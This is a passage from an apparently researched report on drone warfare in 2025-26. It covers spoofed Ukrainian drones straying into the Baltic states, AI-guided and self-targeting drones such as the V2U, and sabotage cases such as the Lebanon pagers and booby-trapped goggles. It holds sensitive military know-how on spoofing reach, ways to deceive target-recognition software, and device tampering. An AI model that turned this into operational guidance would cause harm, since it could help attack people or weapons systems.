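On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO mission shot down a drone over central Estonia with a single missile. The Estonian Defence Forces say the drone was in plain sight before the jet fired, and that Russia was spoofing and jamming heavily at the time. This was the first time a NATO fighter had shot down a drone that violated Baltic airspace, according to LRT's *NATO fighter jet stationed in Lithuania shoots down drone in Estonia* (2026).

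The next day a drone alert in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, sent residents into shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) blames Russian interference for that incident too. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace. What Can be Done?* reports that on 8 June a French jet shot down a drone that had entered Latvia from Russia.

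On 1 September, Estonia warned people in eight counties after one drone flew towards the border city of Narva and turned back, and a second crossed the south-eastern border. Turkish fighters took off, but nobody fired and nothing fell to the ground. By midday, no Estonian official had said whose drones they were, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*.

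At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10–11 November, while Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga. One drone warning covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). Lithuanian officials believe that one drone entered from Belarus and flew north across most of the country (Daily Baltic, *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned*, 2026). NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics*, 2026).

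On 27 November another drone briefly crossed into Latvia, which launched an interceptor drone. Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that the interceptor returned to its launch site and that Latvia's military did not say where the intruding drone came from or what happened to it. Estonia also issued an alert that morning, and fighters took off there too.

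Estonia has published the most detailed count. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Martin Herem, said in early December that Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times on 12 days and that six had come down on its territory. Most stayed for only minutes. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted 24 incidents in all three Baltic states between the start of 2025 and May 2026, including some with Russian drones. Some of those incidents involved several drones, and the outlet considers its total too low, so its count is little help in judging whether the incursions have become more frequent.

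### Political damage in Latvia and Estonia

Three days after the Rēzekne strike, Latvia's prime minister, Evika Siliņa, sacked her defence minister, Andris Sprūds, because Latvia had deployed its anti-drone systems too slowly. His party withdrew its support, and she resigned on 14 May, according to Dawn's *Latvian PM resigns over straying Ukraine drones* (2026).

OSW's *Latvia* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, traces the Latvian government's collapse to months of coalition quarrels and calls the drone strike "merely" a catalyst. PISM's *Attempts to form a new government in Latvia*, from another Polish institute, treats the minister's dismissal as the trigger. The two accounts are compatible because a weak coalition can survive until something forces it to assign blame. The caretaker government that followed made air defence one of its priorities, and OSW expected security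 to dominate the campaign for October's election.

The incursions also caused friction between Ukraine and its supporters. In April, OSW (2026) reported that Estonian politicians were frustrated that Kyiv had apologised to Finland at once but played down violations of Baltic airspace. Ukraine's apologies in May may have been partly a response to such complaints.

Russia accused the Baltic states of letting the drones through. On 1 September, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova threatened a devastating response to what Moscow regards as anti-Russian steps in the region, according to Noviny.sk's *Rusko hrozí Pobaltiu „ničivou“ reakciou. V Estónsku zasahovali lietadlá NATO* (2026). Meduza's *Russia protests Estonia’s planned land border closure* (2026) reports that on 23 November the ministry told an Estonian diplomat that allowing the flights came "close to triggering open war with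 Russia". A week later, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko said Russia would take Estonia's "hostile actions" into account in its military planning, according to Xinhua's *Russia to factor Estonia's "hostile actions" into military planning* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of this hostility is due to the drones. Estonia closed its land border with Russia on 1 December because of an attempted arson attack on a defence plant, which it blames on Russian intelligence. Russia protested about the closure and the drones at the same meeting.

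### How far the Kaliningrad transmitters reach

Many accounts trace the drones' diversion to Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said in May that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas there, up from three in early 2025. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that he put their reach at up to 450 kilometres but did not explain how it was measured. Russia has repeatedly denied accusations of electronic interference.

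According to The Insider, a circle of that size covers all of Lithuania, Riga, Warsaw and southern Estonia. A drone inside the circle would receive the false signal only if it were flying high enough for its distance from the transmitter, because the signal travels in a nearly straight line and the curve of the Earth blocks it at low altitudes. In normal weather, the signal's maximum range in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the receiver's height in metres.

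| Height of the receiver | Greatest distance from a transmitter at ground level |
|---|---|
| 100 metres | 41 km |
| 1,000 metres | 130 km |
| 10,000 metres (an airliner) | 410 km |

A tall mast or a hill adds tens of kilometres. The Lithuanian figure therefore roughly fits an airliner at cruising height, but is much too large for a drone close to the ground. Ukraine does not publish how high its drones fly. At least some probably fly very low, since Herem listed poor detection below 100 metres among the gaps in Estonia's air surveillance.

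Kaliningrad is an even less likely explanation for the incidents farthest from it. The Auvere power station is more than 500 kilometres from the nearest part of the territory, beyond even the claimed reach. A false signal might have misled the Auvere drone earlier in its flight, but Russia also has transmitters much closer to the ports. ComplexDiscovery reports that Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, described a network of small jammers, each with a radius of about 25 kilometres, that protects Russian strategic sites.

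Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones* nevertheless attributes diversions towards Finland and the Baltic states to units in Kaliningrad. It cites a Finnish outlet's account of a Telegraph investigation, so it adds no independent evidence. The growth in the number of antennas is relevant, but it does not show which transmitter diverted which drone.

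Kuliešius also said interference with phone networks near Kaliningrad spiked during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia. In Klaipėda, a Lithuanian port 50 kilometres from the border, online bus timetables stopped working because they track buses by GPS. The timing suggests Russia is reacting to the attacks. But Russia would have to transmit at those times whether it wanted to protect its ports or to send the drones into NATO territory, so the timing is not evidence for one purpose over the other.

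### Lost drones and steered drones

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can cross a border without anyone steering it. Melkozerova writes that inertial navigation drifts two kilometres for every 100 flown, so a drone that lost the signal 200 kilometres from Ust-Luga would arrive about four kilometres off course. If thousands of drones fly close to a border, errors of that size will take some of them across it for a few minutes. Most of Estonia's 39 incursions fit this description.

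Inertial drift alone does not explain the course of the drone that flew past Kaunas in November. A direct route from northern Ukraine to Ust-Luga passes roughly 400 kilometres east of the city, and a drone would have drifted about eight kilometres by the time it was as far north as Kaunas. Even an inertial unit ten times worse would account for only a fifth of the gap. A false position or a mistake in the programmed route could explain the rest. Herem said there was no confirmed explanation for a drone that entered Estonia that day after crossing Lithuania and Latvia, and it may have been the same one.

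Spoofing can send a drone hundreds of kilometres astray even if nobody has chosen where it will go. Ukraine's spoofing probably did this to many of the Russian drones that entered Belarus in 2024, although Ukraine was presumably trying to protect its cities, not to attack Belarus. If Russia were only defending its ports, one would expect a similar pattern on NATO's border.

Several governments go further and accuse Russia of aiming the drones. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said Russia was "deliberately redirecting" them, according to Ukrinform's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones toward Baltic states*. His Estonian counterpart, Margus Tsahkna, made a similar accusation in May, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026). Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Ukrainian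 intelligence had data confirming it, according to RBC-Ukraine. That data does not appear to be public, and Ukraine has a strong interest in this explanation because the alternative is that its weapons are failing over friendly territory.

Other officials and analysts are more cautious. After a Ukrainian drone crashed in Estonia in August 2025, the head of Estonian military intelligence, Colonel Ants Kiviselg, said that Russia was jamming to shield important sites and was not targeting Estonia or NATO, TVP World reported. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German foundation that monitors Ukraine's air war, describes claims of systematic takeover and deliberate redirection as "likely exaggerated" and navigation errors caused by interference as more plausible in most cases. Herem's list of possible causes includes human and technical errors in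 setting the route, electronic interference, and physical damage from Russian air defences.

The low number of incursions also counts against systematic steering. Herem said Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia during the period. Even if that means only 2,000, fewer than 2% entered Estonian airspace. If Russia could steer drones at will and wanted them in Estonia, it passed up nearly every opportunity. This comparison does not rule out that Russia steered a few.

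The Rēzekne strike is the most suspicious case. If two of the three drones did hit the same depot, chance does not explain it well, because a drone that comes down at random will usually land in a field or forest. Russia might have aimed them. But if the drones carried cameras and software that looked for oil tanks, they could also have found the wrong tanks without Russia aiming them. No public account establishes what guidance they carried. If the second explanation is right, the strike shows that when weapons choose their own targets, a navigation error can lead to an accurate attack on the wrong country.

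Russia could also be transmitting to protect its ports, knowing that some drones will end up in NATO countries and welcoming that result. The Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* argues that Moscow uses the incidents to shift the political consequences of Ukraine's attacks onto the Baltic states. But Russia could exploit the incidents without having planned them. If it had planned a provocation, it would probably have had its story ready from the start, yet EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, found that Russian state television covered the March crashes with restraint at first. Commentators only later suggested that the Baltic states had opened their skies, and one spoke of a *casus belli*, a reason for war.

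The best investigation so far, by Estonia's Internal Security Service into the August 2025 crash, could not determine whose actions had brought the drone to Estonia. The service examined the debris, found explosive residue and used residents' recordings of the flight. The evidence indicated that the drone was Ukrainian and had probably entered Latvia from Russia, then flown straight into Estonia. The investigators found no sign that anyone had targeted Estonia. They needed evidence from Russia, which was not cooperating, and prosecutors closed the case after about four months. Russian interference is the most likely cause of many of the incursions, but there is no proof that Russia deliberately steered the drones into NATO territory.

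### Russia's claim of Baltic permission

The Russian Foreign Ministry says it has documented Ukrainian drones flying through Estonian airspace with Estonia's tacit consent. Estonia agrees that drones have crossed its airspace, so records of those flights would not prove that it allowed them. Veridica's *Did Ukraine intentionally violate NATO airspace* reports that Russia's foreign intelligence service has also accused Latvia of planning to let Ukraine attack from its territory.

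The Baltic governments deny all of this. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, told PBS that her government had made clear to Ukraine that Latvian airspace was off limits. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately planned routes through Estonian airspace, and Herem said the surviving drone parts provided no evidence that it had.

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung rejects the Russian claim, arguing that a NATO member could not make such an arrangement without the alliance's consent. This argument is weak because a government could act secretly or break an understanding with its allies. Stronger evidence against the claim is that allied jets shot down two of the drones and others hit a power station and an oil depot. Countries would have little reason to agree to a secret corridor that repeatedly forced their citizens to take shelter.

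### The Russian drone at Galați

Russia's own drones also enter NATO countries. On 29 May, a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Galați, in eastern Romania, and wounded two people. Livingstone treats this case separately from the Ukrainian drones because Russia launched this one itself.

Galați is close to Reni, one of the first places that Lima protected, so Ukraine's defences could in principle push a Russian drone into Romania. There is no public evidence that this happened at Galați, and a programming error or a malfunction could have had the same result. Even if Ukrainian spoofing had diverted the drone, the allies would almost certainly have held Russia responsible for launching an armed drone towards their border.

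### The same technique with different neighbours

Russia and Ukraine both lose drones to each other's spoofing, but their stray drones endanger different people. Ukraine's stray drones usually come down in Russia or in countries that support Ukraine. Most of the Russian drones known to have left Ukraine's airspace under suspected interference went to Belarus, Russia's ally, although a drone diverted near the Danube could reach Romania.

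Latvia's government fell a week after the Rēzekne strike, while the Belarusian government did not have to explain itself to voters or publicly demand that Russia change its routes. UNDEF's *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos, ¿Rusia los redirigió?* recounts that Sprūds was in Kyiv delivering drones to Ukrainian forces when the March drones crashed, and had to cut the visit short. Russia can therefore damage Ukraine's relations with its suppliers by accident. Ukraine has no comparable way to damage Russia's relations with Belarus, which depends on Moscow.

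Ukraine's choice of targets makes this difference harder to remove. Ukraine could plan routes farther from the border, but the ports it wants to hit are close to Estonia and Finland, so even a small error on the final approach can send a drone into their airspace. The Baltic states are working with Ukraine on technical and operational ways to reduce the incursions. Making Ukrainian drones more resistant to spoofing would also protect the countries near their routes.

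So far Ukraine has lost goodwill but has kept its allies' support. The foreign ministers of the Nordic and Baltic countries jointly rejected Russia's accusations and called the incursions "a direct consequence of Russia’s illegal war of aggression". They thus blamed Russia without taking a position on whether it steered the drones. After the May shoot-down, Tsahkna said that Ukraine had every right to strike military targets in Russia. Diversion would be far more valuable to Russia if it led these governments to oppose the strikes.

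### Interceptions and restraint

NATO usually warns the public and sends up fighters, but the fighters often do not fire. Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, commander of Estonia's forces, said they could not engage a drone if there was the slightest risk of their actions carrying over into Russian territory. The drone that the Romanian jet shot down in May was over central Estonia, well away from the border. In November, Lithuania's crisis centre gave poor weather and the dangers of firing as possible reasons why the jets had not shot down their target.

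NATO has since strengthened its defences, changing its Baltic mission on 1 August from air policing to air defence, which gives it more active means of responding. Herem said that Estonia already had weapons that could destroy drones, but that keeping them ready around the clock in peacetime would take more than 1,000 people all year. Estonia could mobilise them if an attack threatened, but calling up reservists for occasional stray drones would be unreasonable. Russia's interference therefore places on countries at peace some of the same burden that Ukraine bears because it is at war.

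A NATO member that feels threatened can also request consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty. Article 5 commits members to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. In September 2025, Poland requested Article 4 consultations after Russian drones crossed its border, and Estonia did the same after three Russian fighter jets entered its airspace. Romania's foreign minister said the Galați strike could justify another request.

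All three of those cases involved Russian aircraft. After the cluster of Ukrainian drones in March 2026, no Baltic government signalled that it would invoke either article. By the end of May, no member had invoked Article 5 over any of the incidents, including Galați, and there is no sign that one has since. The allies have therefore treated Ukrainian drones that Russia may have diverted much more leniently than drones that Russia launched.

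This restraint has held under fairly easy conditions. Naharnet reported that stray Ukrainian drones had not recently killed or injured anyone, and officials reported no injuries in the Baltic states on 11 November. Yet two drones hit an oil depot and one hit a power station, so avoiding casualties also depended on luck. Russia's threats grew sharper over the autumn, but no acknowledged military strike on a Baltic state followed.

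Poland and Lithuania have warned of a more dangerous possibility, that Russia could collect fallen Ukrainian drones and use them to stage an attack on a NATO member. The wreckage would then wrongly implicate Ukraine. Nobody has shown that Russia has done this, but finding Ukrainian parts would not be enough to rule it out.

Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry, asks what would happen if a diverted drone hit a school and killed civilians. He expects that establishing who launched it and whether anyone interfered with it could take several days. The government would face demands to respond long before then. Estonia spent about four months investigating a single drone in a field, and could establish only who had launched it.

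## Camera-guided drones: escaping radio interference and gaining new weaknesses

Jamming and spoofing work only on drones that depend on outside signals. By the summer of 2024, that dependence was causing many Ukrainian attacks to fail. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed official told Reuters the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%. To get around the problem, both armies now control some drones through an optical fibre and let others finish the flight with a camera and an onboard computer. Camera-guided drones are much harder to jam, but their software can mistake one object for another, and the enemy can study that software if a drone comes down intact.

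### Cables and cameras

The small quadcopters that attack soldiers and vehicles near the front send video to a pilot and receive commands by radio. Chivers (2025), who followed the development of Ukraine's semi-autonomous drones for the New York Times Magazine, writes that jammers became standard around command bunkers and artillery and also appeared on tanks and rocket launchers. A hill or the curve of the Earth can also break the radio link.

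An optical fibre unwinds behind the drone and carries the video and commands as light, which a radio jammer cannot affect. The pilot still sees and chooses the target. But long cables are heavy, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* notes that they reduce a drone's payload and endurance.

Camera guidance avoids that weight. Underdog, a small module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, attaches to an ordinary attack drone. The pilot flies towards the target, marks it on the screen and hands control to the software, which steers towards it with or without a radio link. In a test that Chivers watched, the drone kept closing in on a moving car whatever the driver did. It was an easy test, in daylight, with a single slow car and no branches or power lines in the way. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to units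 at the front.

Early versions of Underdog took over from the pilot for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the fifth version could do so for the last 2,000. At 70 miles an hour, about as fast as these drones fly, that lengthens the automatic part of the flight from 13 seconds to just over a minute. If the link is down, the pilot cannot call off the attack during that minute, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

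Russia has put similar guidance on the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that originally cost about $300. CSIS cites reports of roughly 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025, compared with 400 of the Lancet, a $50,000 drone with similar capabilities. After an operator picks the target, the Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background. It does not identify what the object is, so it cannot detect that it is following the wrong one.

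| How the drone finds its target | Effect of radio jamming | Main remaining limits |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers by radio | Can cut the link and crash the drone | The radio link |
| A pilot steers through a fibre | None on the controls | Weight of the cable |
| A pilot marks the target, software finishes | Little once the software has taken over | Losing the target or following the wrong object |
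| Software selects the target | None if the drone needs no outside signal | Recognition errors and outdated terrain images |

Spoofing has no effect on a drone that does not use satellite navigation. Nets, cages and guns still work because they stop the drone physically. But radio detectors cannot pick up a drone that transmits nothing, so defenders may have less warning.

The newsletter Trench Art describes the jamming problem as largely solved for Ukraine's drone units. That may be true for crews that have the new guidance, but at the end of 2025 Chivers found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

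### What the hit rates count

Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can use camera guidance to continue an attack after losing its radio link. Near the occupied village of Borysivka, Ukraine sent two ordinary drones against a suspected drone team in a group of warehouses, but Russian jammers stopped both. A different pilot then marked one of the buildings and released a Bumblebee. It lost its link on the way down and still hit an outside wall, though it was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

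DroneXL (2026) reports that the maker's sales pamphlet claims a direct-hit rate of over 70%. How impressive that is depends on which flights the maker counted.

The 70% hit rate comes from a sales pamphlet, which is weak evidence whether the figure covers every launch or only the drones that get close enough for the pilot to mark a target. If it covers every launch, the improvement is large. If it covers only the drones that get close enough, and 60 of every 100 do, the unit scores 42 hits per 100 launches, no better than many pilots managed by hand in 2024.

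Technicians told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. But a skilled pilot can't control a drone once jamming has cut the link, so camera guidance is most valuable against an enemy with many jammers. Using it against an enemy with few jammers might reduce accuracy.

### Russia's V2U

A person still picks the target for Underdog and the Molniya, but Russia's V2U, a small propeller-driven attack drone, can reportedly pick its own. Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of the V2U in June 2025 and described autonomous target selection as the drone's key feature (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

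Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that the V2U, a Russian drone, presumably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. It had only one satellite-navigation module, probably because Ukrainian interference had pushed Russia away from satellite navigation. Its Chinese minicomputer was built around a Jetson Orin, an image-processing module from the American company Nvidia. The drone also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and UNITED24 Media adds that operators could use this link to fly it manually.

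According to CSIS, the battery-powered version has a range of 40–60 kilometres and carries a warhead of up to three kilograms. A laser altimeter helps it fly low without satellite signals. Its recognition software is reportedly YOLOv5, a publicly available detector from the same family as the one Woo and Lee attacked with printed patterns.

The extent of the V2U's autonomy is harder to establish. CSIS describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then struck. CSIS treats this as evidence of autonomous target selection, but the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the seven drones in May.

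V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other outside link. That is much better evidence that nobody was steering them, although a drone without a link could also be flying to a fixed point. Calibre Defence cautions that the drone's ability to find targets depends on how well Russia has trained its models. TechRadar notes that the claim that the V2U uses AI comes from Ukrainian intelligence and has not been independently confirmed.

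The V2U may also use its camera to coordinate. Groups of six or seven fly in formation, and when air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. CSIS suggests they recognise one another by markings on their wings, but cannot confirm this. If they do, bad light or fog could break up the group as well as hide the target.

### The wall in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian officials and drone experts quoted in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) said Russian operators had programmed it to fly to the station. When it arrived, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded against a wall.

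No public account establishes the cause of the crash. The recognition software may have worked correctly, since a drone can identify the right tank and still fail to find a clear path to it. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the drone's developers had trained it in virtual reality to track specific objects. If the virtual scenes contained few obstacles, that could help explain the crash.

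This drone had no antennas, so jamming would not have stopped it. It missed its target but still harmed people nearby, as a Geran diverted over a city can. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

### A Swedish drone that ranked its targets

In January 2026, on a snow-covered test range in Sweden, a drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Amir (2026) reported the test that September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. People had drawn the map the drone relied on. They also set the mission's limits and started it, according to NV's Ukrainian summary of the article. A pilot stood by with a working radio link throughout but did not intervene.

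The drone belonged to BAE Systems and the software to Scaleout, a Swedish company. NATO's connection is fairly loose. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) explains that NATO chose Scaleout for DIANA, its programme supporting start-ups. BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike.

A human-drawn boundary can keep a drone away from a village or a friendly unit, but only if the drone's estimate of its position is correct. If the estimate is three kilometres off, the area the drone searches will be too. The boundary also doesn't stop the software from mistaking a tractor inside that area for a military vehicle.

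Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a winter demonstration with a different drone and different targets. Heavy fog and low contrast between objects and the snowy ground made detection difficult. When the software lost a target, the drone flew to the target's last known position and looked again. Scaleout reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres, but gives no count of missed or false detections. The company also lists satellite-navigation drift among the sources of error, so the system apparently still relied partly on satellites.

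Scaleout's drone ran a YOLO detector on a Jetson Orin, the same combination that examiners found in the V2U. The two drones may therefore share some weaknesses, although their developers trained the detectors on different images.

### Keeping the model up to date

A person flying a drone by radio can recognise a lorry under a new kind of netting, but a recognition model may need retraining to do so. Scaleout warns that camouflage, arctic conditions and new types of target degrade these models' performance. The Institute for the Study of War found in 2025 that people still had to modify and train models for new or complex surroundings. Stored terrain images also go out of date when snow falls or shelling flattens a village, so a drone may need new pictures even if its targets look the same.

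Scaleout's answer is to train a model at each ground station on the local unit's recordings. The stations share the changes to their models but not the recordings, and every unit receives the combined model. One battalion's recordings of a type of camouflage can then improve detection for all the others.

Russia has a comparable product, at least on paper. Mushtra-E, from the drone maker Kronshtadt, automates retraining with data from the user's own aircraft and has versions for air bases, field units and headquarters. But CSIS found no public confirmation that the company's AI software is in service on its drones, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

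Both approaches require recovered recordings, which one-way attack drones seldom provide. Russia has partly solved this with a reconnaissance version of the V2U that carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. Ukraine can use ordinary reconnaissance drones for the same purpose. The side that flies and recovers more reconnaissance drones should find it easier to keep its models current.

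### What a captured drone reveals

The computers in these drones are commercial products that Ukraine can also buy. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in Zaporizhzhia were Jetson Orins, which cost a few hundred dollars. The company told Kramer that it sells them to students, developers and start-ups in many countries but not in Russia, and that they are widely available from resellers.

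CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in Russian drones. American firms had supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while China supplied less than 9% of all the components. China provides far more of the V2U's other parts, including its motor and navigation module. Ukrainian examiners therefore learn more from this hardware about Russia's suppliers than about how well the drone recognises targets. The hardware can still show what kind of drone it is, and the Nvidia modules and missing antennas first led air-defence commanders in Zaporizhzhia to suspect autonomous guidance.

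The software is more revealing. The computer from the 6 July attack was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials told Kramer they could see the terrain images that guided the drone and the types of target it had been trained to attack. Other drones from the same trials failed to explode and came down intact. Software from captured V2Us also suggested Russia was developing a cargo version.

Russia studies Ukrainian drones in the same way. Chivers obtained two Russian intelligence reports on the Bumblebee. One was based on a damaged drone that Russian forces had collected near the front. That report praised the quality of the electronics, noted the shortcomings of a prototype and predicted that the technology would be effective.

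A captured recognition model could be worth more than any of this, because it would help a deceiver predict much more reliably whether a deception will work. These examinations do not show that either army has used a captured model this way, though an army that had would have good reason to keep it secret. There is a clear precedent in navigation, where the engineers behind Lima use the wreckage of Russian drones to update their spoofing.

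Captured software also becomes less useful with each update. Underdog had reached its fifth version by summer 2025, and Russia had removed the modem from the V2U within a few months of Ukraine first publishing an examination of the drone. Russia could also encrypt the software on later drones. But an update helps only the drones that receive it, and thousands without it may already be in boxes near the front.

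### Whose drones fall on enemy ground

A one-way attack drone ends its flight on or near the enemy, so the side that launches more of them usually gives away more samples. If 1% of the Molniyas launched in September 2025 came down intact, Ukraine could have collected 22. The Bumblebee's makers claimed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. If all were attacks and 70% hit, about 300 missed, and Russian soldiers could have recovered some of them.

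The defender of a city has an advantage in recovering drones to study. Russia tested its self-targeting drones over Zaporizhzhia, which Ukraine controls, so Ukrainian investigators could examine the ones that failed. Interceptor drones that Ukraine launches over its own territory also fall there if they miss, so Russia can't examine them. Near the front, the two sides' opportunities are more even because each army sends attack drones over the other's positions.

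What software the enemy can recover also depends on the type of drone. A drone that drops a bomb and returns, like the one in the Swedish test, brings its software back if it survives the mission. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable needs no recognition model, so the enemy may find none in the wreckage.

Ukraine's military intelligence publishes many of its findings online, but the two Russian reports on the Bumblebee became public through a journalist. Russia may therefore have learned much more from captured drones than is publicly known.

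## Tampered equipment and penetrated drone networks

Studying a captured drone helps an army counter the next one, but tampering with the enemy's equipment before it is used, or breaking into its operators' accounts, can do more immediate damage. The table lists the best-documented recent cases. None is a proven compromise of an autonomous weapon's perception system, meaning the sensors and software it uses to navigate and recognise objects.

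| Case | What the intruder could do | What it could not do | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies, 2024 | Set off hidden explosives | Track people through the pagers | Israel set the devices off over two days |
| Russian drone pilots' goggles, 2025 | Reportedly injure the wearer | Control the drones | Russian sources publicised the plot |
| Malware in Ukrainian drones, 2025 | Reportedly hinder Russia from studying or reusing them | No proven effect on Russia's own drones | No public outcome |
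| Russian drone operators' accounts, 2025–26 | Watch flights and read chats | Steer the drones | The access stopped yielding useful intelligence |

Israel has acknowledged the pager operation. The other cases rest mostly on anonymous sources or on claims by one side.

### Pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Most of the pagers belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group then fighting Israel. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had approved the pager operation, according to L'Orient Today.

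Two retired officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, described the preparation in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. Work on the walkie-talkies began more than ten years before the attack. Hezbollah bought over 16,000 of them, but its fighters would carry them only in battle. So in 2022 Mossad started work on pagers, which members would carry all the time. By September 2024, about 5,000 pagers were in use.

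Hezbollah was already buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Mossad set up shell companies, including one in Hungary that licensed the Gold Apollo brand, and manufactured the pagers itself. Fortune (2024) reported that Gold Apollo said it had no part in designing or making them. Mossad also hired the saleswoman Hezbollah usually dealt with, who did not know who employed her. If Hezbollah had checked the brand and the saleswoman, it would have found both genuine.

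Mossad's director gave the order to detonate the pagers after hints that Hezbollah was growing suspicious, because a discovered device would have been worthless. One of the officers said that Israel could not use the pagers again, but that the attack left people in Lebanon afraid to switch on their air conditioners the next day.

CBS News puts the toll of the two attacks at about 30 dead, including two children, and 3,000 injured. L'Orient Today's *How rigged devices and front companies sparked deadly explosions in Lebanon* (2024) gives a death toll of over 40. The officers say they designed the pagers to hurt only the person holding them, and some videos show bystanders unharmed. But Mossad could not see who was holding each pager, and some of the walkie-talkies exploded at funerals.

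### Goggles and cable spools

Pilots of small attack drones often wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In February 2025 a spokesman for a company that supplies the Russian military told the state news agency Tass that every set of goggles in one batch contained explosives, according to the NZ Herald. The War Zone's *Explosive-Laden Goggles Sent To Russian FPV Drone Operators* (2025) reports that volunteers had unwittingly passed on such goggles in aid packages.

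Accounts of the damage conflict. Several Russian sources said their side had discovered the plot before any goggles exploded. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), a Telegram channel later reported that at least eight operators had been injured and that about 80 sets of goggles had come from one anonymous donor. Both accounts could be true if they describe different shipments. If each explosion injured one person, roughly one set in ten exploded as intended.

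Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine behind FPV goggles explosions in Russia, source claims* reports that a source in Ukrainian military intelligence said his agency carried out the operation. The newspaper could not verify this, as The Jewish Press (2025) notes. The agency had a reason to claim the operation even if it was not responsible, since Russian crews who distrust donated equipment will use less of it.

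A year later, a Russian Telegram channel reported that booby-trapped spools of optical fibre for drones had killed at least two servicemen (Khomenko, *Russian Soldiers Killed by Rigged Fiber-Optic Cables Intended for FPV Drones*). If that report is accurate, the warnings about goggles did not protect Russian units from a similar trap in another product. Tampering with one type of product probably works only once, but the saboteur can then switch to another.

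### Malware for whoever captures the drone

In the spring of 2025, Forbes reported that Ukraine was putting malware in its own drones in case Russian forces captured them. According to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations*, the malware was meant to stop those forces from studying the drones or flying them again, and possibly to let Ukraine take over any they flew.

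The evidence is thin. Xataka On traces the concern to a video on social media that reportedly came from Russian sources. Later articles mostly repeat Forbes, so they do not confirm it independently. There seems to be no public case of Ukraine taking control of a drone that Russia had captured and reused.

If the reports are true, the malware would make it riskier to study downed drones, and the army that collects the most enemy drones would face the most risk. A front-line crew that wants to fly a captured drone the same day would be in more danger than an intelligence laboratory, which can examine the drone on an isolated computer.

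### Inside the Russian operators' accounts

From at least mid-2025 until February 2026, Ukrainian hackers watched Russian drone operators at work. InformNapalm, a volunteer group that investigates the Russian military and supported the hackers, made the operation public on 20 February. Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Belarus’s cell towers to bomb Ukrainian power plants* (2026), citing InformNapalm, reports that the hackers broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel. They could see flight paths, missions and internal chats but could not control the drones.

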